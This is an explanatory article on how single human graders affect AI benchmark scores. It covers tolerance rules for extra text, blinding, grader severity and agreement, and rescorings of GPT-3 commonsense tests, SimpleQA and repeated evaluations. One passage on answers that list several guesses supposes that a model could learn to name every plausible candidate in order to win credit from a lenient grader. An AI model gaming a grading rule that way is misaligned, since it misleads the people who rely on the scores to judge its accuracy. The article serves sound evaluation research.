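# Single-Grader Evaluation of AI Outputs: Reliability, Blinding and Agreement

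## How one person's judgement becomes a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do and to compare it with other models. Most of these models are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that produce text in reply to text. The public usually sees the results as one number per model, either the percentage of answers correct or an average mark. A program works out that number for a multiple-choice test, but in many other tests a person, called the grader, reads each answer and decides what mark to give it. In a single-grader evaluation, only one person marks each answer, usually the same person throughout, so the score depends on that person's judgement as well as on the model.

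### Why some answers need a reader

A program can mark any answer that has only one correct form, or a few. Before marking begins, the test's designers write an answer key listing the answers that count as correct, and the program looks for a match. Sums and multiple-choice questions are marked this way. Computer code is nearly as easy to mark, since a program can run it and test whether it works.

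Outputs are hard to score automatically when many different texts would be good answers. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, give the examples of a chatbot, which has many plausible replies to the same remark, and a document, which different writers can summarise in different ways. Most automatic measures for such text in 2020 counted the words or phrases an output shared with a human-written reference text, and Celikyilmaz and colleagues judged that these measures still fell short of reproducing human decisions. The problem is more acute in medicine. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, note that matching against preset answers allows objective comparison but misses whether advice suits the situation and is useful in practice.

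Models have improved enormously since 2020, but researchers still grade some outputs by hand, partly because they now ask models for longer and harder work. A mathematical proof in ordinary prose has no final figure to look up, so a grader has to check the steps. A proof-checking program can do this only if the proof is in a formal language, and legal opinions and research reports can't be checked that way at all. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, write that researchers still treat human evaluation as the gold standard for long answers, especially in fields that demand expertise, such as healthcare, science, law and policy.

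Counts by Mei and colleagues show that more papers are using human evaluation, but they make up a smaller share of the total. At the 2023 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, 192 of 289 papers on long-form text (66%) used it, compared with 351 of 806 (44%) in 2025. These counts are approximate, because three language models sorted the papers by majority vote and about a fifth of those the team checked by hand had been wrongly included. AI judges, meaning AI systems that do the grader's job, now do much of the other marking. Half of the 284 papers that the team read closely used one. Researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing its marks with a person's, so if that person grades carelessly, the AI judge is held to a careless standard. At EMNLP, another large conference, the share of papers in which people and AI judges marked the same qualities rose from 4% in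 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

### One answer, from prompt to percentage

Researchers prepare the outputs before a grader sees them. In *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts*, an October 2026 comparison of three chatbots, the researchers typed each patient scenario word for word into a new conversation, with memory features switched off where the platform allowed it. They kept only the first complete response and recorded the chatbot, its version and the date. Then they removed anything that identified the chatbot, gave each response a random code and passed it, along with the prompt, to two raters with medical degrees. Other studies are less careful about some of these steps.

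Suppose the question is which deficiency causes scurvy, and the key lists "vitamin C" and "ascorbic acid". If the output is "a lack of ascorbic acid", the grader finds it in the key and marks it correct. If the output is "not eating enough fresh fruit", the key doesn't cover it. The answer is true in a way, and a sympathetic grader would say it clearly shows knowledge of what scurvy is, but a stricter one would say the question asked for a nutrient. In a single-grader evaluation, one person makes this decision and nobody else reads the answer.

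For longer answers, the grader works from a rubric, a set of written rules for what earns credit and how much. A rubric might give one point for the cause of a disease and another for its treatment, and take one off for dangerous advice. Marks take different forms. Among the papers that Mei and colleagues read, 26% asked graders for a yes-or-no verdict, 22% asked them to pick the better of two texts, 22% used a scale with labels such as "poor" and "excellent", and 21% used a numerical scale.

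The grader's marks are then averaged into a score. Suppose the grader has marked 170 answers from one model, the median number of outputs that people marked in those papers. If 111 are correct, the model scores 65.3%, and each answer is worth about 0.6 of a percentage point. If eight of the 111 were doubtful in the way the fresh-fruit answer was, a stricter grader would have accepted only 103, for a score of 60.6%. A rival model with 107 correct answers, none of them doubtful, would lose under the lenient grader and win under the strict one. Someone who sees only the two models' percentages can't tell that their order depended on eight judgements.

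### Where the grader enters

The grade for the scurvy answer depended on a tolerance rule, which sets how much extra, partial or flawed text an answer may contain and still count as correct. The rule may be a paragraph in the rubric or just the grader's habit. Mei and colleagues found that only 52% of papers included guidelines of any kind for the marking task. Readers of the other papers can't reconstruct the tolerance rule.

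Graders also differ in severity, a steady tendency to mark lower or higher than other people do. A grader of any severity can be consistent or inconsistent, depending on whether an answer they passed on Monday would pass again on Friday.

Blinding means hiding from the grader which model or person produced each answer. The evaluation in *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs* (April 2026) was unblinded. The raters knew which of the two versions had written each answer, and the paper lists this among its limitations, since expectations could have raised or lowered the marks.

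Finally, the grader may have a stake in the result, such as a developer grading their own company's model or a researcher whose hypothesis holds only if one model wins. Among the papers for which Mei and colleagues had some description of the graders, 13% used their own authors.

Inter-rater agreement is how far separate graders independently give the same marks to the same answers. Intra-rater consistency is how far one grader gives the same marks when grading the same answers again. In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) describe the usual test for intra-rater consistency, in which the grader marks some of the old items again after some time has passed and the two sets of marks are compared. A single-grader evaluation can include this test, but it can't measure inter-rater agreement, which requires a second grader. Neither measure establishes that the marks are right,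 because two graders can make the same mistake and one grader can repeat it.

### How common the practice is

Studies typically use more than one grader. Mei and colleagues reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that 77% gave the number of graders. Among those papers, the median was three, with 32% using three and 20% using two. An earlier survey of 173 papers, *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023), also found a median of three.

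An evaluation is single-grader if each answer gets one mark from one person, however many people are on the team. If three people divide the answers among themselves, the result is still a single-grader evaluation, but with three different standards in it. *LongEval* (2023) surveyed 44 papers on summaries of long documents and found that in 33 of them several people marked each summary. The other 11 papers, a quarter of the total, showed no sign of a second reading.

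Small panels are common in healthcare. In 22 of the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, the panel had only one or two members (their table combines the two). *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 142 studies. The median panel was smallest, at two graders, in clinical decision support, where models suggest diagnoses and treatments to doctors. Ideally, this area would have the largest panels, because a bad answer can harm patients.

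Even when several people grade the same answers, researchers often don't publish how far the graders agreed. Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers on text generation from 2008 to 2018 and found information on agreement in only 24 (18%). The share across the field is probably lower, because they counted only papers in which someone could have measured agreement. They left out those in which an author simply inspected the outputs by hand, which is the plainest form of single-grader evaluation. Reporting seems to have improved since. Sixteen of the 24 papers dated from 2016 or later, and Mei and colleagues put the share at 46% for their recent sample. The two surveys covered different conferences and kinds of text, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, though I see no reason to doubt its direction.

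Many studies don't report whether their graders were blinded. Of the 142 healthcare studies, Tam and colleagues found 41 (29%) that stated they were blinded, 20 (14%) that stated they were not, and 80 (56%) that gave no information either way, which leaves one study unaccounted for. In most of those 80, the graders probably knew the source of the outputs, because researchers who blind their graders have good reason to report it. Other reviews give lower figures. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) counted 16 studies (11.7%) that described blinding. Of the 24 studies in *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* (August 2026), six hid the source fully, four hid it in part, and 14 either did not hide it or did not report doing so. Mei and colleagues give no comparable figure for language research in general, because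 none of their 37 questions concerned blinding.

"Blinded" can mean two things. Tam and colleagues define a blinded assessment as one in which the grader doesn't know whether a human or an AI wrote the response. That definition suits studies comparing doctors with a chatbot, but it is of little use for comparing chatbots, where the grader shouldn't know which model wrote each response. Of the 142 studies, 29 compared models with one another. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, from October 2026, used blinding in the wider sense, with five experts marking answers from five models without knowing which model had written each one.

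### The case for using one grader

The most obvious reason to use a single grader is to save time. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (September 2026), two reviewers with medical training each scored 6,600 responses, or 13,200 readings in total. At two minutes a reading, which is a guess and perhaps a low one, the scoring would have taken 440 hours, and a single grader would have needed 220.

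Money doesn't always solve the problem, because few people may be qualified to grade. Celikyilmaz and colleagues describe a task in which a model writes the sentence that one scientific paper uses to cite another. Graders have to understand both papers and know how academics write, so the researchers used specialists in the field instead of online workers. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) also links the small number of graders to the difficulty of recruiting experts, and Tam and colleagues suggest this difficulty as a possible explanation for the small panels in clinical decision support.

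Critics of single grading can overlook the trade-off between the number of graders and the number of answers graded. Tam and colleagues found that studies with more graders tended to mark fewer answers. With a fixed number of expert hours, a researcher can have one person read 400 answers or two people read 200, and the larger sample may well be better when the answers are clear-cut. Mei and colleagues faced this choice. After three weeks of training, their five readers took separate batches of papers, so most papers had one main reader, and a lead author rechecked 105 of the papers. The team had planned to cover more papers but cut back because the work was so difficult.

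Using one grader is also faster. Adding a second means finding and training that person, waiting for their grades, and then resolving disagreements between the two. By then, the developer may have replaced the model.

One argument for using a single grader is that every answer is marked to the same standard. If two graders split the answers and the harsher one gets most of Model A's, Model A will look worse than it is. A single grader who is just as harsh will lower every model's score, but the order of the models may well stay the same. Amidei and colleagues similarly observe that a strict judge and a lenient one can disagree on nearly every mark while their marks still rise and fall together. The argument holds if the grader is equally strict with every model. That condition can fail unnoticed when a tolerance rule happens to suit one model's style of answering, or when the grader knows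 which model is which.

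## What counts as a correct answer: extra text, partial answers and generous readings

In 2019 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, ran a small pilot test that applied different tolerance rules to different models. He presented it that December at the NeurIPS workshop *Context and Compositionality in Biological and Artificial Neural Systems*. The test had six tasks with about 40 questions each. OpenAI's GPT-2 and similar models, which continue whatever text they receive, could output ten words, and Marcus gave credit if any of the ten matched the answer. Google's BERT, which fills a gap in a sentence, could output only one word, but Marcus reworded the query beforehand to help it. He credited unexpected right answers by hand and counted "questionable" answers as correct. GPT-2 averaged 20.6% and BERT 34.5%.

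These averages aren't directly comparable, because GPT-2 had more chances and BERT had easier questions. An example from *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay Marcus published in The Gradient the next month, shows how nonsense can pass under an any-word rule. The prompt put one cookie on each of four plates and left GPT-2 to supply the total, which it gave as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". All three numbers are wrong, but if there had been five plates, the same answer would have counted as correct because it contains a 5.

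If each word had an independent 2.3% chance of matching, about 21% of ten-word outputs would contain a match. The words in a real sentence aren't independent guesses, so luck probably explains much less of GPT-2's score than that. Nobody knows how much the rewording helped BERT either, so the 13.9-point gap could have been wider or narrower under the same marking rule. In the essay, Marcus repeated GPT-2's 20.6% as its "accuracy" and left out the marking rule.

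### Rescoring the GPT-3 tests

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis later published every answer with its mark, so anyone can mark the answers again. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports 157 tests of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Most prompts were the beginning of a little story, which the model had to continue. Marcus and Davis marked a continuation as a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and "flawed" if it was nearly correct, or barely possible but clearly not the best. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They later gave 80 of the prompts to a newer version (*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus, 2022) and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers.

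The score depends on what one does with the flawed answers:

| Flawed answers count as | 2020 | 2022 | Improvement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | 45.2% | 50.0% | 4.8 |
| half right | 50.3% | 55.0% | 4.7 |
| right | 55.4% | 60.0% | 4.6 |

Both scores are ten points higher in the bottom row than in the top row, but the improvement between the two years is almost the same. This is partly luck, because about 10% of the answers happened to be flawed in each year, so both versions gained equally from leniency. If 20% of one version's answers had been flawed, it would have gained twice as much as the other.

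The rule also changed between the two tests, which matters more for the trend. In 2020 GPT-3 often repeated parts of the prompt, and Marcus and Davis didn't count this against it, because repetition doesn't demonstrate a failure of understanding. In 2022 they used what they called a strict scale, on which a significant stylistic error made an answer flawed. Two of that year's eight flawed answers do little more than repeat the prompt. Under the 2020 rule, both might have passed, which would have made the score 52.5% and the improvement 7.3 points instead of 4.8.

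Some of the marks are hard to reconcile. In item 10 of the 2022 list, a diner with no spoon pours soup into a napkin. GPT-3's answer was to ask the waiter for a spoon or, failing that, "a fork or a straw". Davis and Marcus failed the answer, calling it fine except for the fork. The prompt in item 32 names four composers in a photograph, gives one birth date and one death date, and calls for a conclusion about when the photograph was taken. GPT-3's answer correctly put it after the birth of the youngest man it had a date for, but added that the place was Paris and the year 1918. Nothing in the prompt supports either detail, but the answer passed. One can defend both marks with a rule that allows invented details but fails implausible ones, since 1918 is possible and a fork is no use for soup, but the definitions of success and failure don't include such a rule.

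Another grader could easily have marked differently, as Scott Alexander did in one case. Alexander, a blogger who had rerun six of the prompts that the 2020 model failed, gave half credit to an answer about a lawyer going to court in a bathing suit. Davis and Marcus got a very similar answer and marked it as a failure. They pointed out that, unlike Alexander's, their answer suggested a court might allow bathing suits in hot weather.

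Marcus and Davis called the 2020 totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on a game powered by a version of GPT-3, and discarded those the game handled well, without recording how many. The list also contained near-duplicates, and most prompts appeared twice because the model ran at two settings. A 45% success rate on such a list is weak evidence of how often GPT-3 was right in general. The same warning should apply to the 2022 comparison, which reuses the list. With 80 prompts, an improvement of five percentage points means four more correct answers.

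GPT-3 is long obsolete, and current models have little trouble with problems involving missing spoons. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists further tests of this kind up to July 2025, including one that tested three versions of ChatGPT on 20 handmade mathematics problems.

### What a grader can do with extra text

The fork and the Paris photograph are both extraneous text, meaning anything in an output beyond the answer the question asked for. Extraneous text takes several common forms, and a strict grader treats each one differently from a lenient grader.

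| Extraneous text | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation after the answer | Read to the end and fail the answer for a later error | Stop reading once the answer is complete |
| Several guesses | Give no credit | Give credit if one guess is right |
| Hedging | Require a firm answer | Ignore the expressions of doubt |
| Correct answer with a false explanation | Fail it | Pass it |
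| Padding | Deduct marks | Ignore it |

Four of the 2020 tests show that extra text after a correct answer can change the grade. They used two versions of a story about children on a camping trip who scare away a bear while their tent is leaking. Each time, GPT-3 correctly said that the children still had to deal with the leak, then added another sentence. Marcus and Davis passed the answer that recommended the story as a book for children. They marked another flawed because it added a meaningless remark about the narrator's life. A third answer called the story a metaphor for how people deal with problems and passed, though the comment beside it reads "I hesitate to mark this wrong" (the "I" suggests that one of the two was marking alone). The fourth answer failed after adding that the children "are like people".

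A grader who stopped reading at the leak would have passed all four. Stopping early would also change marks throughout the list. In at least nine of the 70 failures, the graders accepted the opening words in their comments and objected only to what followed. Passing those nine would give 80 successes, or 51%, with the flawed category unchanged.

Answers that list several guesses are a more serious problem. If any correct guess earns credit, the best strategy is to name every plausible candidate, and a model could learn to do that. Hedged answers are less clear-cut. "Probably vitamin C, though I'd check" contains a definite answer, and a grader who gives it no credit penalizes the model for expressing uncertainty.

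Padding rarely makes an answer false, so a grader with an answer key can ignore it. Other rubrics penalise it. *OmniStepBench* (2026), which tests models that carry out tasks with software tools, instructs its AI judge to deduct points for verbose output and unnecessary steps. That makes sense if the test is meant to measure efficiency, but the score then mixes efficiency with correctness.

### The written rules of current benchmarks

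AI judges now do most of the grading on short-answer benchmarks. Because they need instructions, benchmark designers have had to write down how lenient to be. A human grader could follow the same instructions.

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, has one of the most detailed rules. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines its three grades. An answer is correct if it fully contains the answer in the key and contradicts none of it. An answer that contradicts the key is incorrect, even if the model hedges. Everything else, including "I don't know", is "not attempted". Under this rule, an answer that names the right footballer and adds a second, wrong one is incorrect, even if the model says it isn't sure about the second.

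A year later, a Google team revised both the questions and the grading rule in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). To find weak points, the team had an AI judge grade each answer ten times, with its randomness turned up, and then read the answers on which the grades differed most. Those answers tended to contain extra information, give an approximate number, say that the information didn't exist, or politely avoid the question. One answer correctly named Sri Prakasa as a governor of Assam but said he left office a year later than the question implied.

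Under the new rule, the judge grades only the direct answer and ignores additions that don't contradict the key. If a model mentions several candidates but eventually commits to one, the judge grades that one. If it never commits, the answer counts as not attempted, whereas the original instructions gave such a list as an example of an incorrect answer.

This small change affects the headline score. With c correct, i incorrect and n unattempted answers, Wei and colleagues calculate it as

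F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

so an incorrect answer costs more than an unattempted one. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and 450 wrong and leaves 50 unattempted, and that 50 of the wrong answers are lists of guesses that include the right one. Its score is 51.3% under the original rule. Under the new rule those 50 count as unattempted, and the score is 52.6%. A grader who gave credit for any correct guess would arrive at 56.4%.

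Haas and colleagues also changed how the judge marks numbers. The key gives the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as 2,111,578. The original judge marked a model's answer of 2,111,532, which was 46 visitors off, as incorrect. The revised key accepts answers within about 5% for very large numbers and about 1% for medium-sized ones, but still requires an exact match for small counts. Adding these ranges to the key raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4, the equivalent of about 20 more correct answers.

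Researchers don't always use the benchmark's own rule. *Cortex* (2026) instructs its judge for SimpleQA questions to mark an answer incorrect if it "adds a false claim", although the judge receives only the answer extracted from the output. If the extra date in the Sri Prakasa answer were false and the extracted answer included it, that answer would fail here but pass under the Verified rule. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a more lenient rule, under which the judge accepts any answer that "matches, implies or covers" the key and ignores explanations. A grader could reasonably read "covers" as permission to pass a list of guesses.

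Other benchmarks have added grades for borderline answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses "partially correct" for an accurate answer at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 when the question asks for one decimal place and the key says 24.8. Its index is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions, so a partial answer counts as zero. With 40 correct, 40 incorrect, 10 partial and 10 unanswered out of 100, the index is 0. If the judge had to grade each partial answer as correct or incorrect, the index could be anywhere from −10 to 10. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds the grade "unknown" for when the judge can't tell whether the answer agrees with the key. A human grader could use that grade too, which would show readers how many decisions were close.

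Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, has a simpler rule. The judge extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with the key and returns yes or no. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) used this procedure but sent the judge only the last 1,500 characters of each response. Earlier text doesn't affect the mark unless the model states its answer there, where the judge can't see it.

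A false explanation therefore does not lower a model's score on this benchmark. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how often correct answers came with false steps. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 of the benchmark's physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and separately recorded whether the final answer was correct and which step, if any, contained the first false claim. The final answer was correct in 154 solutions, or 65%, but 24 of those contained a false step, so a grader who insisted on sound reasoning would have passed only 130, or 55%. The strict rule lowers the score by ten points, about as much as in the GPT-3 tests, though these models were among the best available and the questions were far harder.

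All these rules assume that the key is right. A grader who follows a wrong key will mark right answers wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole exam, approving 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam. The repairs covered the wording of questions as well as the keys, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of bad keys alone. Still, errors in the test material can change a score about as much as a different tolerance rule can.

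### Length, confidence and vague guidelines

Extra text can also change a mark without the grader intending it. Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji tested this in *Style Over Substance* (2023) by adding flaws to machine-written answers and asking people and AI judges to compare them. Answers with factual errors did better than those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Length also seems to matter on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public chooses between two anonymous answers. When the organisers adjusted the rankings for length and formatting in August 2024, several models changed places, and length had the most influence of the features they examined.

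A confident tone can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had models write more and less assertive answers and asked paid online workers to mark the errors. The workers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers. Because models differ in tone, a single grader who trusts confident prose will miss more errors from some models than from others. All three findings come largely from people judging without an answer key. An expert comparing a short answer with a key is less likely to be swayed by tone, but the same expert reading a two-page medical opinion may be swayed nearly as easily as the online workers.

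Good guidelines could help by telling the grader what to ignore. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Jie Ruan, Wenqing Wang and Xiaojun Wan, 2024) examined papers from leading language-processing conferences and found that only about 30% of those using human evaluation released their guidelines. About 77% of the released guidelines had at least one weakness, such as an ambiguous definition or no instructions for unusual cases. Mei and colleagues more recently found a higher release rate, but their figure doesn't measure whether the guidelines were clear.

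A rubric can also introduce the biases it should prevent. *EvoRubric* (2026), which covers AI-written rubrics for medical answers, includes a review step to find criteria that reward length without clinical value or require irrelevant formatting. The step also checks for criteria that no human grader could verify.

Guidelines also have to cover unclear criteria and answers that only half meet a criterion. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) requires the AI judge to answer "no" in both cases, so a model can lose credit because someone wrote a bad criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to stop a fault in one part of an answer from lowering the mark for another. Its judge marks one criterion at a time and must disregard any failure unrelated to it. Under that instruction, GPT-3 would lose no marks for the fork on a criterion that covered only whether the diner requests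 a spoon.

Vague grading rules are easier to repair when graders write down their reasons. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), human experts mark reports from 0 to 3 on several qualities, and a 0 on any of them leads to automatic rejection. Reviewers then read the expert's explanation and, on some of the qualities, raise a 0 if the explanation describes work that deserves a 1 under the rubric. They can do this only if the grader has explained the mark, and many single graders record only scores.

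### The arguments for leniency and strictness

The argument for leniency is that a test of knowledge should measure knowledge. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, the marking program for a set of school mathematics problems looks for the answer after four hash signs and marks any response without them as incorrect, so a model can solve every problem and still score zero. The rule is quick and perfectly consistent, but a low score could mean either poor arithmetic or a failure to follow formatting instructions.

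Even a judge that reads for meaning can be too strict. Wei and colleagues had a person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions as a check on the key. The AI judge rejected 56 of the answers, but the team read them and found that 15 were right. Overly strict matching can also affect which questions enter a benchmark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was meant to contain questions that models got wrong, and its instructions warned reviewers that exact matching sometimes rejected correct answers. Reviewers had to check that the model had really failed, because otherwise an easy question could be mistaken for a hard one.

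The argument for strict grading is that people receive the whole output, including any errors that accompany a correct answer. A patient may read the right diagnosis followed by a dangerous dose, or a student may copy a correct result with a false derivation. A lenient grader would pass both outputs. Strict grading also removes the reward for listing guesses, although the SimpleQA Verified rule does this without failing every answer that contains something extra.

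The better rule depends on what the score is meant to show. A lenient rule suits a claim about whether a model can produce the right answer, and a strict one suits a claim about whether people can rely on its output. Problems arise when someone uses scores from one rule to support the other kind of claim. When outputs are long enough to contain both a right answer and a serious error, graders would do better to give one mark for the answer and another for everything around it, as Yeadon and colleagues did. The second mark takes more work and is less reliable. In their trial run, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% on whether the solution contained an error, and only 43% on which step contained the first error.

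## How one grader's strictness and inconsistency distort a score

Even with a clear tolerance rule, graders working through hundreds of answers miss some errors and reject some good answers, and some graders are consistently harsher than others. How much this distorts a comparison depends mostly on whether it affects every model equally.

### Two kinds of marking mistake

When marking answers right or wrong, a grader can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Let p be the true share of correct answers, a the share of right answers that the grader credits, and b the share of wrong answers that the grader credits. Then

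observed score = p·a + (1 − p)·b

A perfect grader has a = 1 and b = 0. Suppose a grader credits 90% of right answers (a = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (b = 0.1), whichever model wrote them. A model that is right 80% of the time then scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 58%. The order is correct, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. When a and b are the same for both models, grading errors always multiply the gap by a − b, which is 0.8 here. The better model loses more points because it has more right answers for the grader to reject and fewer wrong ones to accept.

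The second case, differential error, is worse. Here the grader makes marking mistakes at different rates for different models. Suppose the grader credits 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones from Model A, but 90% and 5% from Model B. If both models are right 60% of the time, A scores 61% and B scores 56%, a five-point lead even though the models are equally accurate. Answer style alone could cause this. The online workers who overlooked more errors in assertive answers had, in effect, a higher b for assertive models. A grader who knows which model is which may have other reasons to treat them differently.

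Anyone who knew a and b could correct the observed score using p = (observed score − b)/(a − b). For the first model above, that gives (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8, or 80%. But someone more reliable than the grader would have to estimate a and b separately for each model by re-marking a sample of its answers.

### Why more questions don't help

The other problem is that the score might have been different with another grader. If R graders each mark all I answers, and they are a random sample of the people who could have done the job, the variance of the average mark is

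grader variance/R + answer variance/I + remainder/(R·I)

Grader variance measures how much graders differ in severity, and answer variance measures how much answers differ in quality. The remainder covers everything else, including lapses of attention and one grader's particular dislike of an answer. Adding questions shrinks the answer and remainder terms but not the grader term, because a strict grader is equally strict however many answers they grade.

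Suppose the severity of possible graders has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a model scores about 60% on 1,000 questions. Papers usually report a standard error based only on the number of questions, √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), which is 1.5 points. That figure already includes the remainder for a single grader, and treating all of it as answer variance makes little difference here. Adding severity gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

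| Graders | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Using ten times as many questions improves a single grader's score by 0.2 points, while adding a second grader improves it by 1.3 points. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (2007) cites a 1971 finding of the same pattern in exam marking, where reliability improved most when the marking team grew from one person to two, and less with each further marker.

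### When severity cancels out

The standard error of 5.2 points applies to a single model's score. If one grader marks two models under the same conditions, the grader's severity largely cancels out, and the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.2 points, or less if both models answered the same questions. If a different grader marks each model, the standard error of the difference is 7.4 points, and a ten-point lead could easily be due to the choice of graders.

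Repeats of published evaluations provide real examples. In the ReproHum project, laboratories rerun human evaluations of language systems with new graders, following the original procedure as closely as they can. In one original evaluation, five people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. Another team repeated it in 2024, and a ReproHum repeat followed a year later. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) gives the scores from the first repeat, and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) gives those from the second.

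| Source of the questions and answers | Original | 2024 repeat | 2025 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.95 | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| New system | 4.71 | 4.52 | 3.85 |
| Baseline system | 4.08 | 4.17 | 3.14 |

All three groups of graders ranked the sources in the same order, although the last group was much harsher. But comparing the new system's score from the 2025 repeat (3.85) with the baseline's published score (4.08) would make the baseline look better. People do this whenever they compare a new model's scores with a human score from an older paper.

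Severity also does not cancel out of a comparison between two models when the grader marks one in March and the other in June, or is strict about something one model does more than the other, such as padding.

### When the order changes too

Other repeats changed the ranking. In one, two graders with internet access checked computer-written definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. Counting only errors that both graders reported, the original study found them in 16% of the first system's definitions, 33% of the second's and 67% of the third's. Belz and colleagues report that the figures in the repeat were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the best system became the worst. When errors reported by either grader counted, the figure was 78% for all three systems.

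One possible explanation is that a grader who credits wrong answers nearly as often as right ones makes a and b almost equal in the error formula, so every model gets about the same score, however good it is. Belz and colleagues also gave the task to language models, which found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the definitions, matching the original order. The repeat is therefore more likely to be the outlier, though Belz and colleagues caution that its graders weren't necessarily careless.

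Graders who count errors can also disagree widely on the totals while agreeing on which systems make the most. Two researchers counted repetitions in the output of six versions of a system that turns data into text, and two people at another institution recounted them. One version's total rose from 79 to 156, another's from 41 to 84, and three that had started at zero got 9, 10 and 13. Belz and Thomson still calculated a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of totals, because both pairs of graders found far more repetitions in the same two versions. In the recount, 11 of the 15 pairs of versions kept the same order. It is reasonable to conclude that those two versions were repetitive, but not that any version was free of repetition.

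Two repeats of the same evaluation can also contradict each other. In the original study, four graders rated meeting summaries from 1 to 5 for informativeness and gave the human-written ones an average of 4.70. In one repeat that average was 4.60, and the scores for the seven sources of summaries had a correlation of 0.99 with the original scores. In the other repeat the average was 2.40, and the correlation was close to zero. Someone who saw only one repeat would have been confident that the original results were reliable or that they were unreliable, depending on which repeat they saw.

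None of these evaluations used a single grader, and one person's marks should be less stable than an average over several people. Across the repeats from 2023 to 2025, Belz and colleagues found that evaluations with more graders tended to give more similar scores when repeated. The task also matters. Three of the most repeatable results came from one study with only three graders, who gave each text a 0, 1 or 2, while the two least repeatable both required graders to count things. Asking graders to pick the better of two texts also tended to work better than asking for a rating, so some of the apparent benefit of large panels may come from their simpler tasks.

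### Five graders and 1,050 financial answers

Repeating an evaluation shows how much a group's average can change, but not how each grader scored. *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025) reports each grader's averages separately. Five chatbots answered ten questions about each of 21 annual reports from large US technology companies, giving 1,050 answers. Five people scored every answer from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy.

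The raters hardly agreed. Mohsin measured their agreement for each chatbot and quality with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ran from −0.07 to 0.13. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in marks that comes from the answers, was just as low. Mohsin concluded that differences between raters outweighed differences between the items they rated.

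It would be natural to blame severity, but the published averages point elsewhere. Averaged over all chatbots and qualities, the strictest grader gave 3.94 and the most lenient 4.09, a difference of only 0.15. So most of the disagreement was about particular answers or particular chatbots. The averages also show what would have happened if only one of the five had done the marking:

| Grader | First place | Last place |
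|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude (4.06) | DeepSeek (3.84) |
| 2 | GPT (4.13) | DeepSeek (3.86) |
| 3 | Gemini (4.17) | DeepSeek (4.05) |
| 4 | GPT (4.06) | DeepSeek (3.86) |
| 5 | GPT (4.15) | Gemini (3.87) |

Gemini ranks first with grader 3 and last with grader 5. Mohsin describes its answers as long and imprecise, so graders who dislike length would probably score them differently from those who don't. Correcting for each grader's overall severity would not remove this disagreement, because graders 3 and 5 differ far more over Gemini than they do in general.

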